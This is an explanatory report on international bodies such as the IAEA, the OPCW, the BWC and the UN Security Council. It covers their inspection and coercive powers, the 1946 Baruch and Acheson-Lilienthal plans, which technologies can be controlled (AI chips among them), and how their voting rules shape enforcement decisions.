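# International bodies that govern catastrophic technologies, and whether they need coercive power

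## The bodies, and what coercion and authority mean here

States have created a handful of international bodies to prevent mass deaths from nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Some send inspectors into reactors and factories. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise war, while the treaty that bans biological weapons has only a tiny office to support it. Since 2023 many people have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence, and much of the disagreement is over how much force it would need and who would control that force.

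These dangers need an international response because misuse in one country can harm people in every other. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) classes anything that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population as a global catastrophic risk. A large nuclear war could do that, and perhaps an engineered pandemic could too. Chemical weapons almost certainly could not, but this report covers them because the treaty that controls them has one of the most elaborate inspection systems in existence and helps show what such treaties can achieve.

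Governments control dangerous technology at home by licensing it, policing it and prosecuting offenders, but no government has that power over states. States might all be safer if none had biological weapons, but each may still want a secret stock in case the others cheat, and each knows that the others can reason the same way. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, describes the bodies that police weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as attempts to solve this "collective action" problem and to prevent free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without showing any itself.

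States gave these bodies their powers by treaty and kept many powers for themselves. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026) requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

### Five bodies

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are structured similarly. All members meet in a general conference. A smaller executive body, with 35 member states at the IAEA and 41 at the OPCW, makes the hardest decisions. A secretariat of international civil servants runs the inspections and analyses the results. Findlay notes that the public often confuses these parts. The confusion matters because the secretariat's experts report suspicions, but government representatives decide whether a state has broken its obligations and what to do about it.

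Both organisations are small for what states ask of them. The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as the year before, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 sites, and applied safeguards (its system for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons) for 190 states. The OPCW has €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and its members approved 210 chemical industry inspections for the year (OPCW, 2025).

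The table compares these two with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Security Council. The IAEA's membership and staff figures come from CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, its founding date from the IAEA (2023) list of members, and the UN's budget from IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

| Body and founding date | Task | Members | Staff and budget | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
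|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Promote peaceful nuclear technology; check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | 181 states (December 2025) | About 2,500 staff; regular budget of €442.1m for 2026 | Yes, under a safeguards agreement with the state | It can suspend a member's rights and report the state to the Security Council |
| OPCW, 1997 | Verify the destruction of chemical weapons; monitor the chemical industry | 193 states | About 500 staff on a 2019 count by Rhodes and Kemp; €82.9m for 2026 | Yes, in all member states | It can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures and turn to the Security Council |
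| BWC, signed 1972, in force 1975 | Ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | More than 180 states | Support unit of three people in 2020, according to Findlay; the parties share the costs | No | No, though a party can complain to the Security Council |
| WHO, 1948 | Coordinate the response to disease; set international health rules | Nearly all states | Several thousand staff; members' dues and voluntary contributions | Only with the state's consent | It has no sanctions for breaches of its health rules |
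| UN Security Council, 1945 | Maintain international peace and security | 15 states, five of them permanent | The UN Secretariat serves it, on a regular UN budget of $3.45bn for 2026 | It can set up inspectorates, as it did for Iraq | Binding sanctions and military force, unless a permanent member vetoes them |

Almost every body has little in the last column, and states intended this. Findlay explains that governments prefer to leave enforcement vague when they write a treaty, because any of them might become the target of enforcement. The weapons bodies can usually do little more than withdraw a member's "rights and privileges", such as technical assistance or a vote. For stronger penalties they must go to the Security Council, the only international body that can impose legally binding sanctions on a state.

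A body with a "yes" in the inspection column has the right to inspect, but it cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. Iran has a safeguards agreement in force. Yet in September 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Agency's General Conference that it had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026). He said the Agency had done no verification on the ground there for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June.

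### Coercion, delegation, pooling and authoritarian design

*Coercion* means making a state or a person comply by imposing or threatening a loss, such as through sanctions, seizure or military force. Much of it involves no international body. For example, the United States kept Syria on its list of state sponsors of terrorism for years, a status that carries economic restrictions, and announced in July 2026 that it would remove Syria from the list.

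*Centralised coercion* is coercion that one international body decides on behalf of all. Syria again provides a mild example. *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for its repeated use of toxic gas, the first time they had punished any member this way, and that the Executive Council restored them in July 2026. The penalty probably deserves little credit for the change that led to this. When Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, its government declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, and the organisation has since said it has reason to believe there were 100 more. The openness that won back the vote came from the government that replaced President Bashar Assad's after he fell in 2024.

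The definition depends on loss, so much of what these bodies do is not coercion. An OPCW inspector coerces nobody by visiting a chemical plant under a treaty that the host state freely joined. Training a country's customs officers is not coercion either, although threatening to stop the training would be. Some cases are harder to classify. Syria, for example, accepted inspection when it joined the treaty in 2013, but it joined under Western pressure, so the consent the inspectors relied on was partly the result of coercion by a group of states.

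*Delegation* and *pooling* are two ways states give up control to a common body. States delegate when they give an international staff the right to act without asking them each time. The IAEA's secretariat, for instance, can seek a special inspection, which is a visit outside the routine programme, without first going to the Board of Governors. States pool authority when they decide jointly by vote, so that a decision can bind a member that opposed it. The IAEA's Board sought consensus for many years, until the dispute over Iran forced it to vote in 2005, and a government that voted against the resolution had to accept it.

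A body can pool a lot of authority among its member states and delegate little to its staff, or the reverse. The Security Council pools authority to an extreme degree, since fifteen governments can bind every member of the UN, but it leaves its staff little to decide. Neither pooling nor delegation amounts to coercion. States could let a secretariat inspect whatever it liked, and let a majority rule on what it found, without giving anyone the means to impose a loss.

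*Authoritarian design* gives a body power which those subject to it cannot contest, have reviewed or take away. Imagine an inspectorate whose director may close any laboratory in the world, need not give reasons, answers to no court and holds office for life. All the elements of the definition are there. If the laboratory's owner could appeal to an independent panel, and if the member states could dismiss the director, the inspectorate would have the same power to close laboratories and its design would no longer be authoritarian. (How to apply this test to real bodies is a longer matter, and a later section works out the criteria.)

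### Power and accountability

The imaginary inspectorate shows why it helps to distinguish what a body can do to a state or person against their will from what that state or person can do in response. People who object that an international body would be too powerful often mean, when pressed, that nobody could stop it. That is a complaint about accountability, and an appeal procedure may resolve it without reducing the body's powers.

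How much power an institution has doesn't determine how arbitrarily it can use that power. A criminal court can imprison someone for life, but it must hear the defence and give its reasons, and a higher court can overturn its decision. A tennis club's committee has almost no power over anyone, yet it can reject an applicant because the treasurer dislikes him.

International bodies have some coercive power and some authority. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member, and the inspectors go unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop them. This is a considerable intrusion on a sovereign state, though the Council can review it. The IAEA's Board has no army and cannot fine anyone. An accused state has the right to make its case to the Board, which Findlay counts in favour of the system's fairness, but he also compares the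 proceedings to an impeachment, a political process conducted in judicial language. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. When they sit on the Board, they may still help to judge whether other states have kept the treaty. India had usually been lenient towards Iran but began to vote against it in 2005. Indian analysts widely linked the change to a nuclear agreement that India was then seeking with the United States. If they were right, Iran's treatment depended in part on a bargain between two other countries. This does not make the Board's conclusions about Iran wrong, but it does mean that a body with very modest powers can use them for reasons that have little to do with the case.

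Depending on members for money is a poor substitute for being accountable to them. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, the European Union (2026) expressed alarm in June that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the IAEA's members had not paid their contributions for the year, including some with the largest bills. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears in November 2025. Some governments pay late because they are poor or because their financial year starts late, so an unpaid bill is not always a protest. But a government can weaken an inspectorate by withholding its dues, without winning a vote or stating a complaint that the inspectorate could answer. A designer who wants members to be able to restrain a body would do better to give them a procedure for doing so.

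### Cheating, incapacity and the lack of a common standard

Whether a body needs coercive power depends heavily on why states fall short of what they promised. Some cheat: they understand the rule, are able to keep it, and break it in secret because they expect to gain. Assad's Syria, with its undeclared weapons sites, is the plain case, and the case for coercion is strongest here. A rough calculation shows what coercion has to achieve. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by cheating, *L* the loss it would suffer as a punishment, and *p* the probability that inspectors detect the violation and punishment follows. The threat deters the government only if

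*p* × *L* > *G*.

If the chance of detection and punishment is one in five, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. Better inspection can make up for weaker penalties, and harsher penalties for weaker inspection, but only up to a point, because the expected loss is zero if either the chance of punishment or the penalty is zero. Under the BWC's own provisions, both are close to zero. The calculation also assumes that a government weighs costs in this way. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon will set *G* so high that few penalties could outweigh it.

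Other states lack the means to comply. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A poor country with an understaffed customs service and hardly any chemists in government may agree with the whole resolution and still fail to carry it out. In the calculation, such a state has no *G* because it gains nothing by failing, so raising *L* only makes it poorer. It needs money, equipment and help drafting the law. Findlay reports that the OPCW, with most of the world's declared chemical weapons gone, now puts more of its effort into monitoring industry and building its members' capacity.

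In a third kind of case, states need to settle on the same rule, though none is cheating or lacks the means to comply. For example, two competent and honest nuclear regulators may demand different tests for one reactor design, and the builder then has to pay for both. The IAEA's budget lists a Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which deals with such problems. Once states have agreed on a standard, most will follow it because the others do, so threatening penalties adds little. That holds only while the standard places little burden on them. If a safety rule slows a country down while its rivals move ahead, the country is tempted to cheat, and there is again an argument for penalties.

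It can be hard to tell from outside which of these problems a body faces. The IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran on 29 January 2026 that it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted unless Iran provided declarations and reports on the affected nuclear sites and access to verify them. Iran replied four days later that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards legally untenable. The Agency had not found that Iran had diverted any material. A government might fail to submit such reports because it has something to hide, because it cannot safely reach its own damaged buildings, or because it rejects the terms of inspection after an attack. If the Board punishes states for missing reports alone, it will sometimes punish one that has not cheated, but waiting for proof may let a state that has cheated carry on for years.

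## Deciding what to control, and whether to own it, license it or inspect it

The IAEA has to ask Iran for reports and access because Iran owns its reactors and its uranium. The first people who tried to design an international nuclear body thought this arrangement could never work, and proposed that the body own the uranium.

Broadly, an international body can own a dangerous activity and forbid everyone else to carry it out, license states or companies to carry it out under conditions, or leave it in national hands and send inspectors. The IAEA and the OPCW mostly inspect. In 1946 ten governments voted for a plan that relied on both international ownership and licensing, though these now sound far-fetched.

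### The case against relying on inspection

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under-secretary, to prepare an American policy on controlling atomic energy. The committee gave the groundwork to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority (a public dam-building and electricity agency). They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians usually call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started with the idea that states would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that this offered no prospect of security as long as states ran their own atomic industries.

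Part of the trouble was technical, because the work that leads to reactor fuel and the work that leads to a bomb are the same for most of the way. An inspector at a uranium mine would see lawful mining and would have to guess what the owner meant to do with the ore. No single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would need to watch every stage from the mine onwards. They would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, who might be hiding a factory that used a new method the inspectors would not otherwise know to look for.

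Barnard and colleagues gave even more weight to the human difficulties. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. These foreigners would question employees of every rank and keep track of where the country's scientists worked, and probably its students too. Able scientists would not want the job, because their motive would be "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Each visit would also imply that the host government might be lying. A government that feared its neighbour was cheating despite the inspectors would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

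### An authority that owns the dangerous stages

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the plants that made enriched uranium or plutonium, the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest, much of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate power with fuel leased from the Authority. Barnard and colleagues estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants and half from licensed ones.

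Ownership would change what counts as evidence of a violation. An inspector who finds a uranium mine learns very little if states are allowed to mine for peaceful purposes. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends, and other governments can react before the ore is moved. The Authority's staff would also be good at spotting violations, because they would be running the world's most advanced plants.

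The scheme depended on controlling uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium yields bomb material only with uranium's help. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, so surveyors could concentrate on limited areas. This was too hopeful, because prospectors later found workable ore in many more countries. The consultants also expected that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

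Licensing depended on a weaker technical claim, that the Authority could "denature" the fuel it leased by mixing in material that made it useless for explosives unless that material was removed in a large and difficult operation. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state which diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. The public soon began to ask how safe this was. According to the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called its leading scientists together in April to examine the question. Denaturing later proved useful for uranium, since low-enriched reactor fuel cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, but much less useful for plutonium.

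Little of the plan involved force. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country it stood in, and they considered a UN guard little more than a token. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones. They also considered how to restrain the Authority. A UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as committees of the US Congress oversee American agencies. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might have to convince the International Court before it could ask for access. The consultants left open what should happen to a state that broke the rules.

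### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, Baruch kept the Authority but loosened the demand for ownership to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. He then added what the consultants had left out. The treaty should set penalties, as certain and immediate as possible, for five offences:

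- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's property or plants it had licensed
- deliberately interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

The five great powers could each veto punishment under the UN Charter, and Baruch wanted to remove that protection in atomic matters: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His reason was that punishment had to come quickly, since by his estimate a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

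Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the opposite order. He proposed that states first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and requiring the destruction of existing ones. An American government paper in the collection of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, puts the deadline for destruction at three months after ratification. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave enforcement to each country. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that he told a committee on 31 July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Under his plan the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over those sanctions.

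The Soviet position on inspection softened during the autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to senior Soviet leaders in October, warning that their side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. The proposal might have been a basis for bargaining over inspection, but it did not address ownership or the veto.

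At the end of December ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and got no further. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) records that the Commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and that the talks ended in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

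### Four explanations of the failure

The veto is the most popular explanation, and delegates worried about it from the start. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that they privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic". But the clause would have achieved less than either side implied. Other states would probably have had to go to war to punish a great power that had seized an atomic plant, and a voting rule would not have made that much easier. They might not have needed a vote at all. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces a press account that lists the Commission's findings, including that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence.

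The order of events was a more practical obstacle, because each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to surveyors and given up its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for others. According to the US Department of Energy history at OSTI, the United States refused because Soviet troops in Europe seemed more threatening as American forces went home. Barnard and colleagues had thought diplomats could settle the timetable later. They granted that it might decide whether other states accepted the plan, but not whether the plan worked.

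Soviet leaders also complained that the scheme would preserve the American monopoly, as Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, did at the UN in October. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of what AI scholars have taken from nuclear history, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider this the main reason for the Soviet rejection. The complaint had some substance. The consultants reassured American readers that sharing theory would not give other countries practical experience of building bombs, so the United States would have stayed ahead for years even if everyone had acted in good faith.

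The fourth explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and no plan would have stopped him. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, seven months before the consultants reported. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. I think this explanation deserves the most weight, but it can't be separated from the American monopoly on the bomb. In the same remark, which the Wilson Center quotes, Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons either. If both leaders had already made up their minds, the quarrels over vetoes and stages affected how the talks failed, but not whether they did. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a longer list of causes, including excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, and there is no way to test which of them mattered.

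### How inspection won

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan, in which the nuclear powers would give some of their material to an international agency that would keep it in a sort of bank for peaceful use. The IAEA grew out of that proposal. Its Statute, in force since 1957, still has traces of the earlier ownership plan. The Agency may own and store nuclear material and build its own plants. When it assists a project, it may examine the reactor's design, approve how the state reprocesses used fuel, and require the state to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

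Governments left most of these powers unused. Talks about an international plutonium store ran from 1978 to 1982 and produced nothing. The clearest remnant of the bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the Agency has owned since 2019. States can buy from the reserve if their normal supply fails.

By 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had bombs and the plants to make more, so an international owner would have had to take these away from three governments. Uranium no longer looked scarce, and countries with reactors to sell preferred to deal directly with their customers and set their own conditions. Inspection required much less of everyone. It also suited the two superpowers, which by the 1960s could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that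 the NPT became possible only then. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons keep their own reactors and accept inspection, while five nuclear powers keep their bombs.

Iraq and Iran both bear out what the consultants wrote about inspection. Iraq joined the NPT and accepted inspectors, but still built a secret weapons programme, which the inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran could enrich uranium openly for years because the NPT does not forbid enrichment for peaceful purposes, so other governments had to argue about its intentions. Still, the consultants' phrase "no prospect of security" was too strong. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than governments feared in the 1960s. Inspection is only part of the reason, since many states that might have built bombs relied on an ally's instead.

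### What makes something controllable

A *chokepoint* is a scarce input or step that a dangerous technology needs and that someone can watch or withhold. The 1946 plan treated uranium as one. Five properties make a good chokepoint:

- **Scarcity.** If everyone already has the thing, there is nothing to withhold.
- **Visibility.** Large plants, heavy power use or unusual equipment give a secret effort away.
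- **Few suppliers.** It is easier to reach agreement with five producers than with five thousand.
- **Slow substitution.** Controls take years to negotiate, and a quick workaround makes the effort worthless.
- **Separable peaceful use.** A body can ban the dangerous form outright only if people can do their ordinary work without it.

The table applies these tests to four candidates. The ratings are rough, and reasonable people could move several of them up or down.

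| Object | Scarcity | Visibility | Few suppliers | Slow substitution | Separable peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | High: bomb material takes years and large plants to make | High for reactors, lower for small enrichment plants | Few states enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | Very slow: every nuclear bomb still needs it | Partial: power reactors use weaker fuel, but the same machines can enrich it further |
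| Scheduled chemicals (those the Chemical Weapons Convention lists) | Low for many ingredients, high for finished agents | Medium: a weapons plant can resemble a pesticide plant | Poor: thousands of plants worldwide | Medium: chemists can devise agents that are not on the lists | Good for nerve agents, poor for bulk chemicals that industry needs |
| Pathogens and DNA synthesis | Low: microbes multiply, and many occur in nature | Low: a small laboratory is enough | Mixed: limited numbers of synthesis firms, but laboratories can buy their own machines | Fast: there are several routes to the same organism | Poor: vaccine research uses the same organisms and methods |
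| Advanced AI chips | High for now | High for large data centres, low for single chips | Very few firms make the best chips or the machines to produce them | Uncertain: better algorithms or many weaker chips may do instead | Poor: the same chip serves harmless and dangerous work |

Fissile material meets these tests best, which helps explain why nuclear inspection is the most developed system of its kind. A list of controlled chemicals becomes less effective when people can substitute unlisted ones. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, OPCW members had to add that family of agents to the Convention's schedules. Biological agents fail almost every test. DNA synthesis is the most likely chokepoint, because a firm can check an order before shipping it, but these checks don't control microbes that someone already has in a freezer.

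AI chips resemble fissile material in how they are made and pathogens in how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why so many proposals focus on computing power. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny people access to the best chips, and calculations can be counted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but these controls alone do not show where a chip goes after it is sold or what its owner does with it. A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

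Better monitoring may also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop meters inside the chips, and another four years to spread them widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period. Diplomats had more time with uranium, which was still indispensable when they agreed on the NPT more than twenty years after 1946.

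### What each choice asks of the body

Ownership gives the clearest warning of cheating and removes the rivalry over who runs the dangerous plants. It also requires states to hand over what they value most, so it would be easiest to set up before they have much to hand over. A single owner brings risks that several would not, such as running its plants badly or choosing sites to please powerful members. Barnard and colleagues admitted that they had no ready answer to how an international body would sell vast amounts of electricity inside national economies. Keeping everyone else out of mining requires coercion, even though running a mine does not, and against a determined state this could mean sanctions or war. Ownership therefore needs more centralised coercion than licensing or inspection, unless states rely on the balance the consultants had in mind, in which states could seize plants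 if another state cheated. A cheating state would then face armed neighbours, and the international body would have little to do.

A licensing body can leave research and industry with many owners and require them to admit inspectors as a condition of the licence. To enforce that condition, it needs to control something they depend on. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the fuel, so a reactor operator who refused an inspection would have risked losing its supply. If a body can only withdraw a certificate, the operator may carry on without one. Licensors also have to keep revising which work counts as dangerous as technology changes, and they will meet resistance whenever they try to withdraw a permission. Licensing involves moderate, mostly economic coercion. At present this comes mainly from national governments, which license their own laboratories and exports, so states that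 depend on a few suppliers may be subject to rules they had no part in making.

States accept inspection because it leaves property and research where they are. It fails when a government turns inspectors away, hides a site, or does lawful work for an unlawful purpose. Inspectors need hardly any coercive power, but the deterrence calculation in the previous section suggests that someone else may need a great deal. With a one-in-five chance of punishment, the loss had to exceed five times the gain. If a ban on all national plants raised that chance to four in five, a loss just over 1.25 times the gain would be enough. These numbers are invented, and a ban would improve detection without making governments any more willing to punish. Even so, a designer who chooses inspection because it seems less coercive may end up needing the harshest penalties.

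## Deciding who votes and who can block

Governments decide by vote whether a state has broken its obligations, so the voting rules affect which mistakes a body is likely to make. Some violators will go unpunished if a few objectors can block a decision, while a body that can act on a narrow majority may punish a state mainly for being unpopular.

### Who gets a seat

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions is missing from the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. This produces 13 designated seats (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The General Conference elects the other 22 members by regional quota, including five from Latin America and four each from Western Europe and Africa.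 Elected members serve two years, and most cannot stand again immediately. Designated members serve one year, but the Board can designate them again every year, so the leading nuclear powers can keep their seats indefinitely.

Governments argued about this arrangement before the Agency existed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the IAEA's archives. The American draft of 1955 proposed a Board with 16 seats, only six of them elected by the General Conference. Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a colonial situation in the atomic age. Belgium, which then produced much of the raw material, replied that there would be no Agency without the producers and that they had a right to be represented.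 Egypt thought countries claiming to be superior in atomic energy should have to prove it. In 1956 a group of twelve governments settled on 23 seats.

India and Belgium both had a point. The main nuclear countries could ignore resolutions from a Board that excluded them, but if they filled the Board, they would be judging their own industries.

The allocation has been hard to change since. Members enlarged the Board in 1963 and again in 1973. Mayhew records one later success, in 1984, when governments amended the designated seats to make room for China. In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase from 35 seats to 43, but the change can't take effect until two-thirds of all members accept it, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. Too few have done so. The designers of a new body should expect its first allocation of seats to last for decades.

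The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council looks more democratic. Under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all members elects every state on the Council to a two-year term, from candidates put forward by each region. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and a group of Western European and other states ten. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. But within these quotas, 16 seats go as a rule to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, and the treaty does not bar them from serving consecutive terms. Findlay observes that negotiators defined the categories for such councils "artfully", so that the most powerful states always have a seat.

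### How many have to agree

The IAEA's Board counts only yes and no votes, so a government that abstains leaves the decision to the others. Most decisions need a simple majority of those votes, and the budget needs two-thirds. On the OPCW's Executive Council, a matter of substance needs yes votes from two-thirds of all members (28 of 41), however many attend, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

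Governments often abstain, so it matters whether a two-thirds majority is counted from all members or only from those present and voting. The OPCW's Council uses the first rule and its full conference uses the second. When the conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, so the penalty passed with the support of fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members. Under the Council's rule, it would have needed 129 votes from the 136 states that took part.

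The Biological Weapons Convention has no council. Its parties meet in conferences and by long practice decide by consensus, so a measure passes if nobody objects. Consensus makes governments more likely to keep the rules, because they have accepted them, and it prevents a bloc from outvoting a single member. But it also lets a state suspected of a violation, or any of its friends, block a finding against that state. Consensus can also make rules go out of date. Wasil and colleagues cite the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and related technology, where critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

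A substantive decision of the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision. The ten elected members have no veto, but any seven of them can block a decision by withholding their votes. Findlay notes that none of the weapons inspectorates gives any member a veto.

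Governments look for agreement even where they could vote. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page says the Council has generally worked by consensus, and the IAEA's Board did so until the dispute over Iran. A majority rule can still have an effect when nobody uses it, because a lone objector who expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

### The Iran vote under different rules

In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted on a resolution, backed by the United States, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted for it, three voted against (Russia, China and Niger) and eight abstained. The one remaining member may have been absent or may have lost its vote, as members do when they owe two years' contributions.

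The table applies other bodies' rules to the same 35 governments.

| Rule | What the resolution needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting yes or no (IAEA Board) | 14 of 26 | Passes easily |
| Two-thirds of those voting yes or no (OPCW conference) | 18 of 26 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members (OPCW Executive Council) | 24 of 35 | Fails by one vote |
| Consensus (BWC practice) | No objections | Fails, with three objections |
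| Nine of 15 votes and no veto (Security Council) | No permanent member against | Russia or China could stop it alone |

Two-thirds of 35 is 23.3, so the OPCW's rule would have required a 24th vote. Iran would not necessarily have escaped under that rule, because governments act differently under different voting rules. The resolution's supporters knew they needed only a simple majority. If they had needed one more vote, they would have pressed the eight governments that abstained, some of which might have done so only because the resolution was going to pass anyway.

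The Board could vote to refer the case to the Security Council, but it could not make the Council act. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Because either Russia or China could veto a resolution, the Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act. Under these rules, a simple majority of the Board can accuse a state, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto punishment.

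### Inspections that go ahead unless a vote stops them

The Chemical Weapons Convention turns the usual vote around for challenge inspections, which one member can demand at any place in another's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the steps:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General, together with the information that made it suspicious.
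2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop it. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
4. The Director-General passes the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to reach its point of entry.
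5. The inspectors' report goes to every member, and the Council considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, which is 31, so any 11 members can ensure an inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both have seats on the Council, nine others are enough, because neither of those two can vote. Opponents have to gather those 31 votes overnight.

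Findlay calls this a "red-light" procedure and contrasts it with the "green-light" procedure in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet come into force. Under that treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so 22 governments could prevent it by abstaining or staying away. If a third of each council supported an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but not under the test-ban treaty.

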